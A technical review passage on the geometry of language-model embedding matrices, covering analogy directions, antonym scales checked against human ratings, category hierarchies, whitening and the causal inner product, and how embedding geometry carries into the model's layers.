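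Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derived the matching ratios from a simple model. They treated each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and assumed that each attribute affects the word's surroundings independently of the others. Changing one attribute then multiplies the frequency of each context word by a fixed factor, whatever the word's other attributes are, which in vector terms adds a fixed direction.

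The model also accounts for the odd earlier finding that analogies still work after researchers remove co-occurrences of the word pairs themselves, such as "king" near "queen", from the text. All the other words that appear near masculine and feminine words contribute to the gender direction, so it doesn't depend on those few co-occurrences.

This theory describes word2vec and GloVe, which learn from windows of a few words, whereas language models learn from much longer contexts. Its main assumption also fails whenever attributes interact. For example, "queen" can also mean a chess piece, a bee or a rock band, and these meanings don't follow from adding femininity to "king". They end up in the part of the difference between the two words' embeddings that is specific to that pair.

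### Scales built from antonyms

Kozlowski and colleagues ran the most thorough test of combined directions in language models. They compared embedding matrices with a survey in which 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, rated 360 words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Each person rated only some of the words, and each word received about 24 ratings per scale.

The researchers dropped 59 words that weren't single tokens, which left 301. They also dropped 12 of the 40 scales, because the scales were too similar to others, had ratings that varied too much or had too few usable antonyms. For each of the remaining 28 scales, they chose ten antonym pairs and averaged the differences, each scaled to length 1:

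direction = (1/10) Σ (positive word − negative word) / ‖positive word − negative word‖

A word's score on a scale was the cosine between its embedding and this direction. Across the 28 scales in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings, and one of 0.3 for only 9%, so the directions range from passing the human-judgement test well to barely passing it. Because an average of 24 ratings is somewhat noisy, even a perfect direction would not reach a correlation of 1.

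Gemma 3 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, but Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, including large ones with separate matrices, showed similar though moderately weaker relationships. Input embeddings therefore contain this information too.

The scales also overlapped in the way people's ratings do. For example, people who call something soft also tend to call it kind. For each pair of scales, Kozlowski and colleagues compared the correlation between the human ratings with the cosine between the two directions in Gemma 3 12B. Across all pairs, the two measures had a correlation of 0.76. When they used the words' scores instead of the directions, the correlation was 0.82 for the survey's words and 0.73 for the entire vocabulary.

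Because the scales overlap, a few dimensions can summarise them. Psychologists have found since the 1950s that three dimensions capture most such ratings: good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. In the Gemma models, the three strongest components explained 40–55% of the variance in the words' scores. If all 28 scales were independent, three components would explain 11% (3/28), or about 17% after allowing for chance patterns among 301 words.

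The first component clearly separated good from bad, and the third roughly matched activity. The second component's main scales were blank–colourful and bland–savoury, and its extreme words included "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other, so it didn't match strength. The embeddings, like human judgements, therefore have a few dominant dimensions, but one of the three is different.

### Moving a word along a scale

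Agreement with a survey shows only that the information is in the matrix, so Kozlowski and colleagues also changed the embeddings. They took the embedding of a word such as "winter", added a vector 0.35 times as long in the direction of "beautiful", and scaled the result back to the embedding's original length. This turns the embedding by about 19 degrees if it was perpendicular to that direction before.

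Next they measured side effects, meaning changes on the scales they had *not* tried to move. They asked the model whether it associated "winter" more with, say, "kind" or "cruel", and compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after the change. They averaged over the ten antonym pairs of each scale and both orders of the two options.

The side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales' directions. In the 1B model they reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. They were smaller in the 12B and 27B models, but the pattern was still clear.

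The proportionality is expected from the geometry. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word by 0.35 along one also moves it by 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 along the other. The experiment also shows that the model responds to the second movement, which means it uses these directions when it describes a word.

This is better evidence than adding an output embedding to the final hidden state, which raises the token's own logit by arithmetic alone. Here the researchers changed the input and measured the probabilities of different words at a later position. But in a tied model, the result may have a simpler explanation. The direction contains the vector of "kind", so if attention just copied the direction to the last position, it would raise the logit of "kind" even if the model didn't treat winter as kinder. An untied model would be a better test, because its input directions don't directly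 affect the logits in this way.

A shift of 0.35 is also large for a nearly orthogonal space. It gives the word a cosine of about 0.33 with the scale's direction, roughly 20 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors at the 12B model's width. Preliminary tests indicated that the output stayed coherent and that the words kept their meanings. But the results don't show how much the natural differences between words matter, since those are much smaller.

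### Interference or a record of real associations?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these overlaps between scales. Some see them as interference, an unwanted side effect of superposition. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the arrangement of the features matters, and rejects an extreme form of this view in which any nearly orthogonal arrangement would do equally well.

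The other view is that the overlaps reflect real associations. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued in 1986 that overlapping representations let a network generalise. If the representations of "soft" and "kind" overlap, what a model learns about soft things partly carries over to kind things. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, say that models use alignment between features to encode relations and share information, and they report the same pattern in hidden states.

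The two views make different predictions:

| | Overlap as interference | Overlap as a record |
|---|---|---|
| Size | close to the random baseline, shrinking as width grows | well above the baseline for related concepts |
| Which concepts overlap | unrelated to meaning | those that people associate |
| Separately trained models | different overlaps | similar overlaps |
| Removing the overlap | cleaner concepts | lost information |

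The sizes of the cosines favour the second view for some pairs of scales. In Gemma 3 12B, many pairs had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, while cosines between random directions at that width have a standard deviation of only 0.016. Many other pairs had cosines below 0.05, which fits either view because unrelated concepts shouldn't overlap much. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives near-orthogonality for unrelated concepts in the output matrix from a model of how concepts produce text, so many small cosines are also expected if geometry reflects meaning.

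The correlation of 0.76 with the survey is stronger evidence, because accidental overlaps wouldn't match people's associations. Word frequency might contribute to the match, though, because positive words tend to be more common than negative ones. If the embeddings encode frequency, the directions for good–bad, kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly would share a frequency component, and people's ratings on these scales are correlated too. Choosing antonyms of equal frequency would show how much frequency contributes.

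We can't tell from the intervention's side effects whether the overlap is meaningful or accidental, because a cosine of 0.3 produces the same movement along the second scale either way.

Kozlowski and colleagues tested the effect of reducing the overlaps by whitening the embeddings. They used a method from Park, Choe and Veitch's "causal inner product", a measure meant to keep separately controllable concepts perpendicular. Whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, which would turn a correlation of 0.50 into 0.40. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlaps faithfully reflect meaning. But whitening also scales up the directions in which embeddings vary least. If those directions contain mostly noise, whitening would lower the correlation even if the overlaps meant nothing.

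Whether to whiten a direction may depend on its use. Kozlowski and colleagues accept that whitening reduces side effects, so the whitened direction might be better for making "winter" more beautiful without also making it kinder. But using it to study what the model associates with winter would lose information.

I think both views are right, but about different overlaps. The large overlaps between related scales match human judgement too consistently to be accidental, while the tiny ones between thousands of unrelated directions look like chance. Guha uses a threshold to make a similar distinction for single tokens.

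### Groups of related tokens

A concept can also be a category without an obvious opposite, such as first names or numbers. In *Aligned at the Start*, Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024) looked for categories in the input embeddings of ALBERT (a small relative of BERT), T5 and Llama 3. They linked each token to its k nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, then used an algorithm to find groups of tokens with unusually many links among them.

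The groups depended strongly on k, the number of neighbours. Llama 3's 128,256 tokens formed only seven groups with 100 neighbours, but 32,535 groups with six, or about four tokens per group. Large groups tended to be broad categories such as names and places, while the smallest mostly reflected the forms of words, as expected if a token's closest neighbours are its own variants.

Khatir and colleagues compared ALBERT's groups of names and places with outside databases. On average, 81% of a group's members belonged to its category (precision) at k = 75, and 76% did at k = 50 and 25. The researchers gave less weight to how many category members each group missed. Number embeddings were also in order. Of the years from 1816 to 2021, 96% were among the three nearest neighbours of both the year before and the year after.

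Separately trained models often place the same tokens near each other. On average, Llama 3 70B and T5 11B shared 64% of a token's three nearest neighbours and 47% of its 50 nearest. The second figure is more relevant to concepts, because the top three may all be variants of the same word. Two random matrices would share almost none. Accidental overlaps between embeddings wouldn't recur in different models, so the shared neighbours support the view that the largest overlaps reflect something about language.

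These results pass the human-judgement test for regions of the space, not for directions. One could turn a group into a concept vector by subtracting the average of all embeddings from the average of the group's embeddings. The calculation for word pairs then applies, with the average centred cosine between members as the share s.

Khatir and colleagues also replaced the embeddings of the names common in India and Pakistan with random vectors around the group's average, slightly less spread out than the originals. They then fine-tuned the models to label parts of speech. Accuracy hardly changed, and a fairness score rose from 0.26 to 0.74 in the smallest ALBERT model.

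The improvement is hard to interpret. In all four models, the scores before and after the intervention add up to exactly 1, which suggests that they are shares of a direct comparison and not separate measurements. The intervention also erased most of what distinguished one name from another, so it may have reduced bias by making the names less informative. It didn't move anything along a concept's direction, so it didn't test steering.

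### Categories within categories

Categories often contain smaller ones, as animals include mammals. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a precise geometry for this. They worked with the output embeddings of Gemma and Llama 3 after centring and whitening them. For each category, they looked for a vector ℓ on which all the category's words have the same projection:

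ℓ · g = ‖ℓ‖² for every word g in the category

Words outside the category should have a dot product of about 0 with ℓ. Moving from "animal" to "mammal" should then add detail without changing how animal-like the result is, so the difference between the two vectors should be perpendicular to the broader one:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet categories and found that the geometry matched this prediction. They also found that categories at the same level, such as birds, fish and mammals, formed the corners of a simple shape.

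Golechha and colleagues object that almost any set of words would give the same result. Take three perpendicular embeddings of length 1, called a, b and c. Let "animal" be their average, (a + b + c)/3, and "mammal" be a alone. Then ℓ_animal · ℓ_mammal = 1/3 and ‖ℓ_animal‖² = 1/3, so the difference is exactly perpendicular to ℓ_animal. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the three tokens mean. (Golechha and colleagues' own example adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2 instead of 0.)

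The argument still holds approximately for real vocabularies, whose whitened embeddings are only nearly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each and found the same perpendicular differences and the same shapes. They found both results again when they replaced Gemma's output matrix with an untrained one.

They also found that "joy" was perpendicular to "sadness" and argued that opposites should point in opposite directions. That objection is less convincing because opposites often occur in similar contexts. The nonsense categories are a better control, and they show that these perpendicular differences aren't evidence of concepts.

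A fairer test of the category vectors uses words that were not used to build them. If a vector represents animals, a new animal's projection should be close to the predicted value. For a nonsense category, there is no reason to expect a new member's projection to be far from 0.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found evidence of hierarchy that doesn't have this weakness. They started by observing that words close together in WordNet's tree of categories tend to appear near each other in text. In their data, this association fell roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted curve was 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance).

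The curve predicts which contrasts between words should be strongest. Take "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". "Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, as are "bird" and "fish", while any plant is four steps from any animal. The fitted association is 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 at two steps and 0.014 at four. The strength of each contrast is then an eigenvalue of the table of associations:

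- plants against animals: 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.11
- "flower" against "tree", or "bird" against "fish": 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80

The broad contrast is stronger, so the direction in which the embeddings vary most should match it, and the next directions should match the finer contrasts. Nava and Wyart proved this for larger trees too. They tested it on many trees of 15 words, using word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's output embeddings. In both, the strongest directions matched the prediction much better than after the researchers shuffled the words' labels. The test depends on each word's position in the tree, so nonsense categories couldn't pass it.

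The co-occurrence model also approximately reproduced the perpendicular differences that Park and colleagues had reported. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchy in the embeddings is real but doesn't require a special mechanism for representing categories, since statistics about pairs of words are enough to produce it. They tested how the embeddings are arranged, not whether adding a "bird" direction would make a model more likely to write "owl" or "robin" while leaving the total probability of animal words unchanged, as Park and colleagues' definition of a concept vector requires.

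## Which measure of angle between tokens is meaningful?

Which measure is meaningful depends on the matrix and the question. Ordinary cosines between embeddings are a property of the model in an input matrix or a tied matrix. In an untied output matrix, they partly reflect an arbitrary split between the embeddings and the scaling step just before them, but a simple correction removes this effect. Whitening also removes it, but a large test in 2026 found no evidence that the directions whitening identifies help carry concepts from one language to another.

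### The same predictions with different angles

Training rewards a model only for its predictions, which depend on the dot products between output embeddings and final hidden states. Suppose we replace every final hidden state h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and every output embedding u with A⁻ᵀu (the transposed inverse of A times u). No logit changes:

(A⁻ᵀu) · (Ah) = uᵀA⁻¹Ah = u · h

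But the dot product between two output embeddings u and v changes from uᵀv to uᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹v, and the angle between them usually changes too.

For example, suppose two tokens have perpendicular output embeddings, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden state (3, 1) gives them logits of 4 and 2. If A divides the first entry of every hidden state by 3, the first entry of every output embedding has to triple. The embeddings become (3, 1) and (3, −1), the hidden state becomes (1, 1), and the logits are still 4 and 2. But the cosine between the embeddings has risen from 0 to 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees.

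Park and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. For any d linearly independent output embeddings, one choice of A makes them all exactly perpendicular to each other and another makes them almost parallel, while the model's predictions stay the same.

Exactly parallel vectors stay parallel under every A, so if queen − king is parallel to woman − man in one version of the model, it is parallel in all of them. The claim that word pairs share a direction is therefore easier to defend than the claim that two concepts are perpendicular.

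### What normalisation rules out

Not every A is possible in a real model, because the model's own layers have to produce the transformed hidden states. Most current models apply RMSNorm before each block and before the output matrix. RMSNorm divides the hidden state by a constant times its length, then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain.

If we ignore the gains for now, an A that stretches some directions more than others changes the lengths of different hidden states by different factors, so the division no longer gives matching results. Only rotations and reflections preserve every length, and they also preserve every angle. In a numerical check in *KroQuant* (2026), rotating random 64-dimensional vectors, normalising them and rotating them back gave the same result as normalising alone, to within 0.0000017. With LayerNorm, the older normalisation step used in GPT-2,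 the error reached 0.92. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so it treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from the rest, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

*SliceGPT* (2024) compresses models by using the freedom to rotate. But according to *ARO* (2026), the input embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation.

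If the gains stay where they are, most rotations change an RMSNorm model's outputs. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that the only coordinate changes that normally preserve the outputs are then reorderings and sign flips. Such changes altered the logits of seven models by at most 0.00013. LayerNorm doesn't permit sign flips, and in GPT-2, which uses it, they altered the logits by up to 106. Reorderings and sign flips that apply to all tokens leave the cosines between them unchanged.

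The ordinary cosine is still meaningful for the input matrix E. The layers receive input embeddings only after normalisation, so changing the cosines would change what the model does.

In untied models with LayerNorm, it makes sense to subtract each input embedding's own average entry before comparing tokens. Adding the same number to every entry of an embedding makes no difference to any layer, because LayerNorm subtracts it again, but it can change the cosine a lot. For example, the vectors (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) are perpendicular, but adding 5 to every entry raises their cosine to 0.95.

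Tying the input and output embeddings also prevents a change of coordinates from altering the cosine. The change turns an input embedding e into Ae and an output embedding u into A⁻ᵀu. If the two must remain the same vector for every token, A has to equal A⁻ᵀ. Only rotations and reflections satisfy this, and they preserve angles.

### The gain before the output matrix

In an untied model, the gains leave a loophole for the output matrix U. Write n for the final hidden state after the division by length, γ for the list of gains and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. A token's logit is then:

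u · (γ ⊙ n) = (γ ⊙ u) · n

The model's predictions depend on γ and u only through their product. In the two-token example, the model could store the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) with gains of 3 and 1, or the embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1) with gains of 1 and 1. The predictions are identical, but the cosine between the stored embeddings is 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

Any invertible matrix is a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection. We can fold a model's other gains into neighbouring weights, rotate its hidden states and put the stretch into the final gain. So normalisation alone doesn't fix the angles between the stored rows of an untied U, which remain as arbitrary as they were without it.

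The remedy is to multiply the gain into U before measuring angles. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that a gain can move into the next matrix without changing the computation. The only changes of basis the model then allows are rotations and reflections, which preserve angles, so the cosines between the vectors γ ⊙ u are as well defined as those in E. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* is a standard tool for this and can also centre the output matrix.

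In tied models, the same stored vectors give two sets of angles. The cosines between the stored vectors describe the tokens as inputs, and the cosines after multiplying the vectors by the gain describe them as outputs. The two sets agree if all the gains are equal.

### The optimiser's preference

Training is more likely to reach some equivalent models than others. The embeddings start with no preferred direction, Adam adjusts its steps separately for each coordinate, and weight decay penalises ordinary length. These features of training could favour solutions in which ordinary angles are meaningful.

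*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives a theoretical argument for this. In its simplified model, each token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and gradient descent aligns a concept's direction in the hidden states with its direction in the output embeddings. In simulations, the average cosine between the two was between 0.97 and 0.99. When the two directions coincide, unrelated concepts are perpendicular by the ordinary measure. The alignment was much weaker in LLaMA-2, and the paper notes that its conditions can fail in real models.

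The optimiser may therefore explain why ordinary cosines work fairly well in untied output matrices, but the result depends on the training settings. Even in E, a well-defined cosine can be uninformative, because it gives every direction equal weight, including any that the layers barely use.

### A warning from recommender systems

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) is the best-known warning about this freedom, and it comes from work on recommending films. The paper studies linear models that predict a user's choices from dot products between user and item embeddings. It compares two common ways of discouraging large weights during training.

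The first method penalises only the product of the two embedding matrices. Stretching one matrix along its axes and shrinking the other to match leaves that product unchanged, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of stretch makes every item perpendicular to every other, while another gives quite different similarities. The second method penalises each matrix separately, which makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues say it is still an open question whether these unique values are the best measure of similarity.

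They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. The item cosines looked very different under different stretches, even though every stretch gave the same predictions.

Steck and colleagues proved their result only for linear models, though they expected similar problems in deep ones. The gain before an untied output matrix allows exactly the same rescaling along the axes, so their warning applies directly to the stored rows of U, but not to E.

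*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replied that the training objective is at fault, not the cosine. It argued that the freedom disappears if training forces every embedding to have length 1, but not if the embeddings are only rescaled afterwards. The proof has a gap, because stretches along different axes can offset each other. For example, multiplying the first entries of (1, 1) and (1, −1) by √1.5 and the second entries by √0.5 keeps both lengths the same but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. With far more vectors than dimensions, such a stretch would almost never preserve all the lengths, so the conclusion holds in practice. However, it doesn't apply to ordinary language models, because they don't force output embeddings to have equal lengths.

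### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues proposed choosing the measure based on how it relates concepts to one another. They defined a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, and represented it with counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. If the differences between the output embeddings of such pairs all point the same way, that direction, g, represents the concept.

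Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary whatever the value of the other. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes. Verb tense and noun plurals aren't either, because they apply to different words.

The causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product, of the form xᵀMy, under which separable concepts are perpendicular. For separable concepts W and Z, this means:

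g_Wᵀ M g_Z = 0

To find M without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues turned to steering. The hidden-state direction that changes W should leave the choice between, say, "king" and "roi" alone, so its dot product with g_Z should be 0. The vector M g_W has this property. They then assumed that if we pick a token at random from the vocabulary, its projections on the steering directions of two separable concepts are independent. Knowing that a random token is French, for instance, says little about its gender. Independent quantities have zero covariance, so:

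g_Wᵀ M Cov(U) M g_Z = 0

where Cov(U) is the covariance matrix of the output embeddings. With M = Cov(U)⁻¹, this turns into the first equation, so both conditions hold together. The resulting measure is:

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(U)⁻¹ y

This is the same as whitening the embeddings and taking the ordinary dot product. The result also doesn't depend on the arbitrary A, since any change to the embeddings changes their covariance to match. Suppose the vocabulary in the two-token example also contains (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both entries then have a variance of 1, and the first two tokens are perpendicular. After the stretch, the variances are 9 and 1, and the whitened dot product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, so the tokens are still perpendicular. Whitened cosines are also the same whether or not we multiply the gain into U.

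The formula depends on strong assumptions, however. The derivation needs as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, which is 4,096 for the model Park and colleagues tested. The assumption about random tokens gives a rare fragment as much weight as " the". Even if all the assumptions hold, they don't determine a single measure, because they leave d positive numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for that choice.

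### The original evidence

In 2023, Park and colleagues tested the measure on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as verb forms, overlapped. In the steering examples they showed, adding the gender direction left the choice between "King" and "king" unchanged, as the theory predicts.

The ordinary dot product also did "somewhat" well, which was a surprise. It differed most clearly from the whitened measure on a few concepts. Under the ordinary dot product, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many separable concepts, but it did so much less after whitening. The English-to-French direction barely overlapped with the related French-to-Spanish direction under the ordinary dot product, but overlapped more after whitening.

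This gave little support to the particular formula. Whitening equalises the variance in all directions, so most pairs of unrelated differences should be nearly perpendicular whatever their meaning. The random measure that Park and colleagues used for comparison was also a weak baseline, because they built it from a matrix with only positive entries. Such a matrix gives one direction far more weight than the others, which makes many unrelated vectors far from perpendicular.

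The method is still in use. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it to study concepts across languages, and Nava and Wyart whitened Gemma's whole vocabulary before selecting words to compare. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder learned no meaningful features from an unwhitened output matrix. The paper supports this with examples of individual words, and doesn't separate the effect of the chosen directions from the general benefit of evening out the variances.

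### The matched-spectrum test

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) did separate the two in *Concepts Whisper*. They took concept directions from a model's hidden states in one language and tried to predict the matching directions in another. The simple method fits a rotation between the two languages. The whitened method rescales the directions with the covariance of the output embeddings, rotates them, and then reverses the rescaling for the second language.

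Whitening rescales vectors along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, by amounts that depend on the eigenvalues (the spectrum). For the control, Acharya and colleagues kept the real eigenvalues but replaced the eigenvectors with random perpendicular axes. Real whitening should do better than this control if the real axes reflect how the model organises concepts, but the two should do equally well if the only benefit comes from damping a few dominant axes by a certain amount.

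The comparison covered 17 models and four language pairs, or 68 combinations. Real whitening beat the simple rotation 50.3% of the time and fake whitening 51.0% of the time. The difference between the two was well within chance (p = 0.95). The result was similar for the three language pairs that didn't include English.

Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from the spectrum and not from meaningful axes. But both versions beat the simple rotation only about half the time, so there was almost no benefit to explain, and the task is not a sensitive test of which axes are right. The test also concerned directions in hidden states, so it doesn't show that whitening is useless for comparing output embeddings. It does remove one of the main reasons to expect the causal inner product to work outside the output step where Park and colleagues derived it.

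### The dual geometry

The same study found that concepts lie along different axes in output embeddings and hidden states. Acharya and colleagues ranked the axes by how much output embeddings vary along them, then calculated how much of each concept direction lay along the high-variance axes. The score is positive when a direction lies more along high-variance axes and negative when it lies more along low-variance ones.

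Concept directions built from output embeddings, for example by averaging the differences between pairs like "king" and "queen", scored about +0.07 in the four models tested. Differences between random tokens scored about −0.10. Concept directions from hidden states averaged −0.28 and were negative in all 17 models. Acharya and colleagues call this contrast a dual geometry.

The −0.28 overstates the effect, because random directions also scored between −0.16 and −0.28. They score below zero because a random direction is spread evenly over all the axes, while most of the variance is in the first few. The hidden-state concepts favoured low-variance axes more strongly than random directions did in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMoE. Over all 17 models, the difference averaged 0.08.

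Acharya and colleagues suggest that models move meaning into low-variance directions and use high-variance ones mostly for grammar. The causal inner product may explain part of the contrast more simply. If g is a concept's direction among the output embeddings, the causal inner product gives Cov(U)⁻¹g as its direction in the hidden states. Dividing by the variance shifts weight from high-variance axes to low-variance ones. In the two-token example, hidden states need to move only a third as far along the axis where the output embeddings are three times as long to produce the same change in logits. So the dual geometry roughly fits the causal inner product, even though the language test didn't support that inner product.

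It also means that a direction from U and one from the hidden states can represent the same concept but have a low ordinary cosine.

### A measure that changes with the context

Some of the researchers who proposed the causal inner product have since argued, in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), that no fixed measure is right for all contexts. They point out that logits aren't probabilities. A steering vector can leave the difference between two tokens' logits unchanged and still change both tokens' probabilities by raising a third token's logit.

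They measure a small change δ in the hidden state by how much it changes the predicted distribution, which is approximately:

½ δᵀ Cov_p(U) δ

Here Cov_p(U) is the covariance of the output embeddings, with each token weighted by its current probability p, so the measure changes with the context. For example, when only " walk" and " run" are likely, it measures only movement along u_run − u_walk.

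Steering based on this measure caused fewer side effects in Gemma 3 4B than adding a concept vector. For example, adding a vector to turn verbs like "maintain" into "maintains" also gave a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to". However, this measure is for changes to a hidden state and doesn't give two tokens a single similarity score.

### Choosing and reporting a measure

| Question | Suitable measure |
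|---|---|
| How close to perpendicular are the stored vectors? | Raw cosine, compared with random vectors |
| Which tokens are similar as inputs? | Raw and centred cosines in E |
| Which tokens does the model predict in similar contexts? | Centred cosine in U, with the gain multiplied in |
| Do the embeddings agree with human ratings? | Centred cosine, with whitening only as a comparison |
| Can two concepts change separately at the output? | Whitened cosine, with a matched-spectrum control |

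Centring is the safer default for output embeddings because their mean has no effect on the predictions of most untied models. The mean of E does affect the model, so raw and centred cosines measure different things and both are worth reporting. Whitening is a poor default for similarity because it lowered agreement with human ratings in the Gemma 3 models.

Tokens can also be compared without using angles between their output embeddings. Steck and colleagues suggest comparing items by the model's predictions instead of their embeddings. For a language model, this could mean running many texts through it, subtracting the average logit at each position, and correlating the logits of two tokens. The result doesn't depend on the choice of A or gain, though it can depend on the choice of texts.

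A reported cosine is hard to interpret without the following details:

- the matrix, whether the model is tied, and whether the final gain was multiplied in
- the tokens used to calculate the mean and covariance, and any constant added to stabilise the inverse
- the mean and standard deviation over random pairs of tokens, measured in the same way
- the lengths of the embeddings, since untrained tokens can have near-zero vectors with meaningless angles

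When a claim depends on whitening, the most useful control to add is the one from Acharya and colleagues, which keeps the actual eigenvalues but replaces the axes with random ones. If the result still holds, it doesn't depend on the axes that whitening took from the model.

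## Does the geometry of the embedding matrix carry over into the model's layers?

The geometry only partly carries over. Directions from the input matrix E are still recognisable in the first layers, and directions from the output matrix U are recognisable in the last ones, but the middle layers mostly use other directions. People usually apply concept vectors to hidden states, for example by adding a "kindness" vector halfway through the network. A direction from E or U is useful there only if the layers preserve it or respond to it.

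There is some reason to expect carry-over, because the hidden state is a running total. After layer ℓ, the hidden state at a token t is:

h_ℓ = e_t + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

However, the later terms can cancel the input embedding e_t or be so much longer that it hardly affects the total.

### Guha's hypothesis about internal features

Guha's capacity estimate assumes that features inside the model overlap about as much as token embeddings do. Guha calls this an empirical hypothesis and bases the case for it on how layers work. A layer takes dot products of the hidden state with its weight vectors, and each dot product depends on the angle between the two vectors. Non-linear steps act only on these results, so a layer can respond differently to two features only if some dot product differs between them. Guha accepts that normalisation and the learned weights could impose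 different limits on hidden states, and that tied embeddings may not be typical of the rest of the model.

The argument doesn't show that features have to be nearly perpendicular. For example, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but the weight vector (1, −0.75) detects the first without interference from the second, because its dot products with them are 1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Such a weight vector exists for each feature in any set with linearly independent directions, although small angles require long weight vectors, which magnify noise.

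When a model has more features than dimensions, some interference between features is unavoidable. But the embedding matrix E may be a poor guide to how much interference the layers can tolerate, because each position uses only one row of E, while several features can be active there at once. Also, an E that isn't tied to the unembedding matrix stays close to its random starting values.

Kozlowski and Boutyline challenge the assumption more directly, because they see overlaps between related features as useful. Their evidence comes from a fairly small set of features with human ratings, while Guha's threshold describes typical pairs, so both could be right. A direct test would compare the typical overlap among thousands of internal features with the typical overlap in the same model's embedding matrix E.

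### Hidden states that crowd together

Nearly perpendicular embeddings can turn into hidden states that all point in almost the same direction. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, ran 100 Wikipedia passages through many models. At every layer, they computed the cosine between the hidden states at every pair of positions in a passage. In GPT-2 small, nearly all the cosines in the deepest layers were close to 1. Qwen3 0.6B showed a milder form of the same trend. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3 32B, the cosines stayed moderate or fell again after an early rise.

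Model size itself seems to be partly responsible for the reduced crowding. Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2-style models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward blocks, and the vectors in the larger models were again less crowded.

They also examined OLMo 3 7B at different stages of training. Cosines rose with depth most strongly before training, and this rise weakened and eventually reversed as training went on. An untrained model's embeddings are almost perpendicular, so its random layers must have made the hidden states point in more similar directions. The layers therefore don't preserve the near-orthogonality of E by default.

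Crowding doesn't contradict Guha's hypothesis, though, because a hidden state is a sum of many features. A long shared component raises the cosines between hidden states, as it does between embeddings, even if the features are perpendicular. The cosines in this study are raw, and centring the hidden states might reveal large differences between them. Projections of raw hidden states onto a token's embedding still need careful interpretation, since most of the result may come from the shared component.

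Unlike the geometry of E, the geometry of hidden states also depends on the input text. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) measured dimension, shared neighbours and cosines at each layer for ordinary prompts and prompts with shuffled tokens. Hidden states tended to spread over more dimensions for prompts that a model predicted poorly.

Most of the variation in hidden states comes from context. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found that differences between contexts of the same token accounted for 79–91% of the variance in 14 models, leaving at most 21% for differences between tokens.

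### Word families after two layers

Shravan tested whether words from the same family stay close together as they pass through the first layers of two small models with 124 million parameters. One model had ordinary tied embeddings, and the other had input embeddings built from each token's bytes. For each of 48 words, Shravan listed the ten nearest tokens at each stage by centred cosine and counted how many were in the word's family, such as "national" for "nation".

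| Stage | Ordinary embeddings | Byte-based embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 28% | 22% |
| After the first layer | 27% | 24% |
| After the second layer | 16% | 23% |

With ordinary embeddings, the neighbours of "nation" in the input matrix included "Nation", "world" and "population". After two layers, its neighbours included "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks". Shravan concludes that the layers replace similarity between word forms with similarity between the contexts they occur in.

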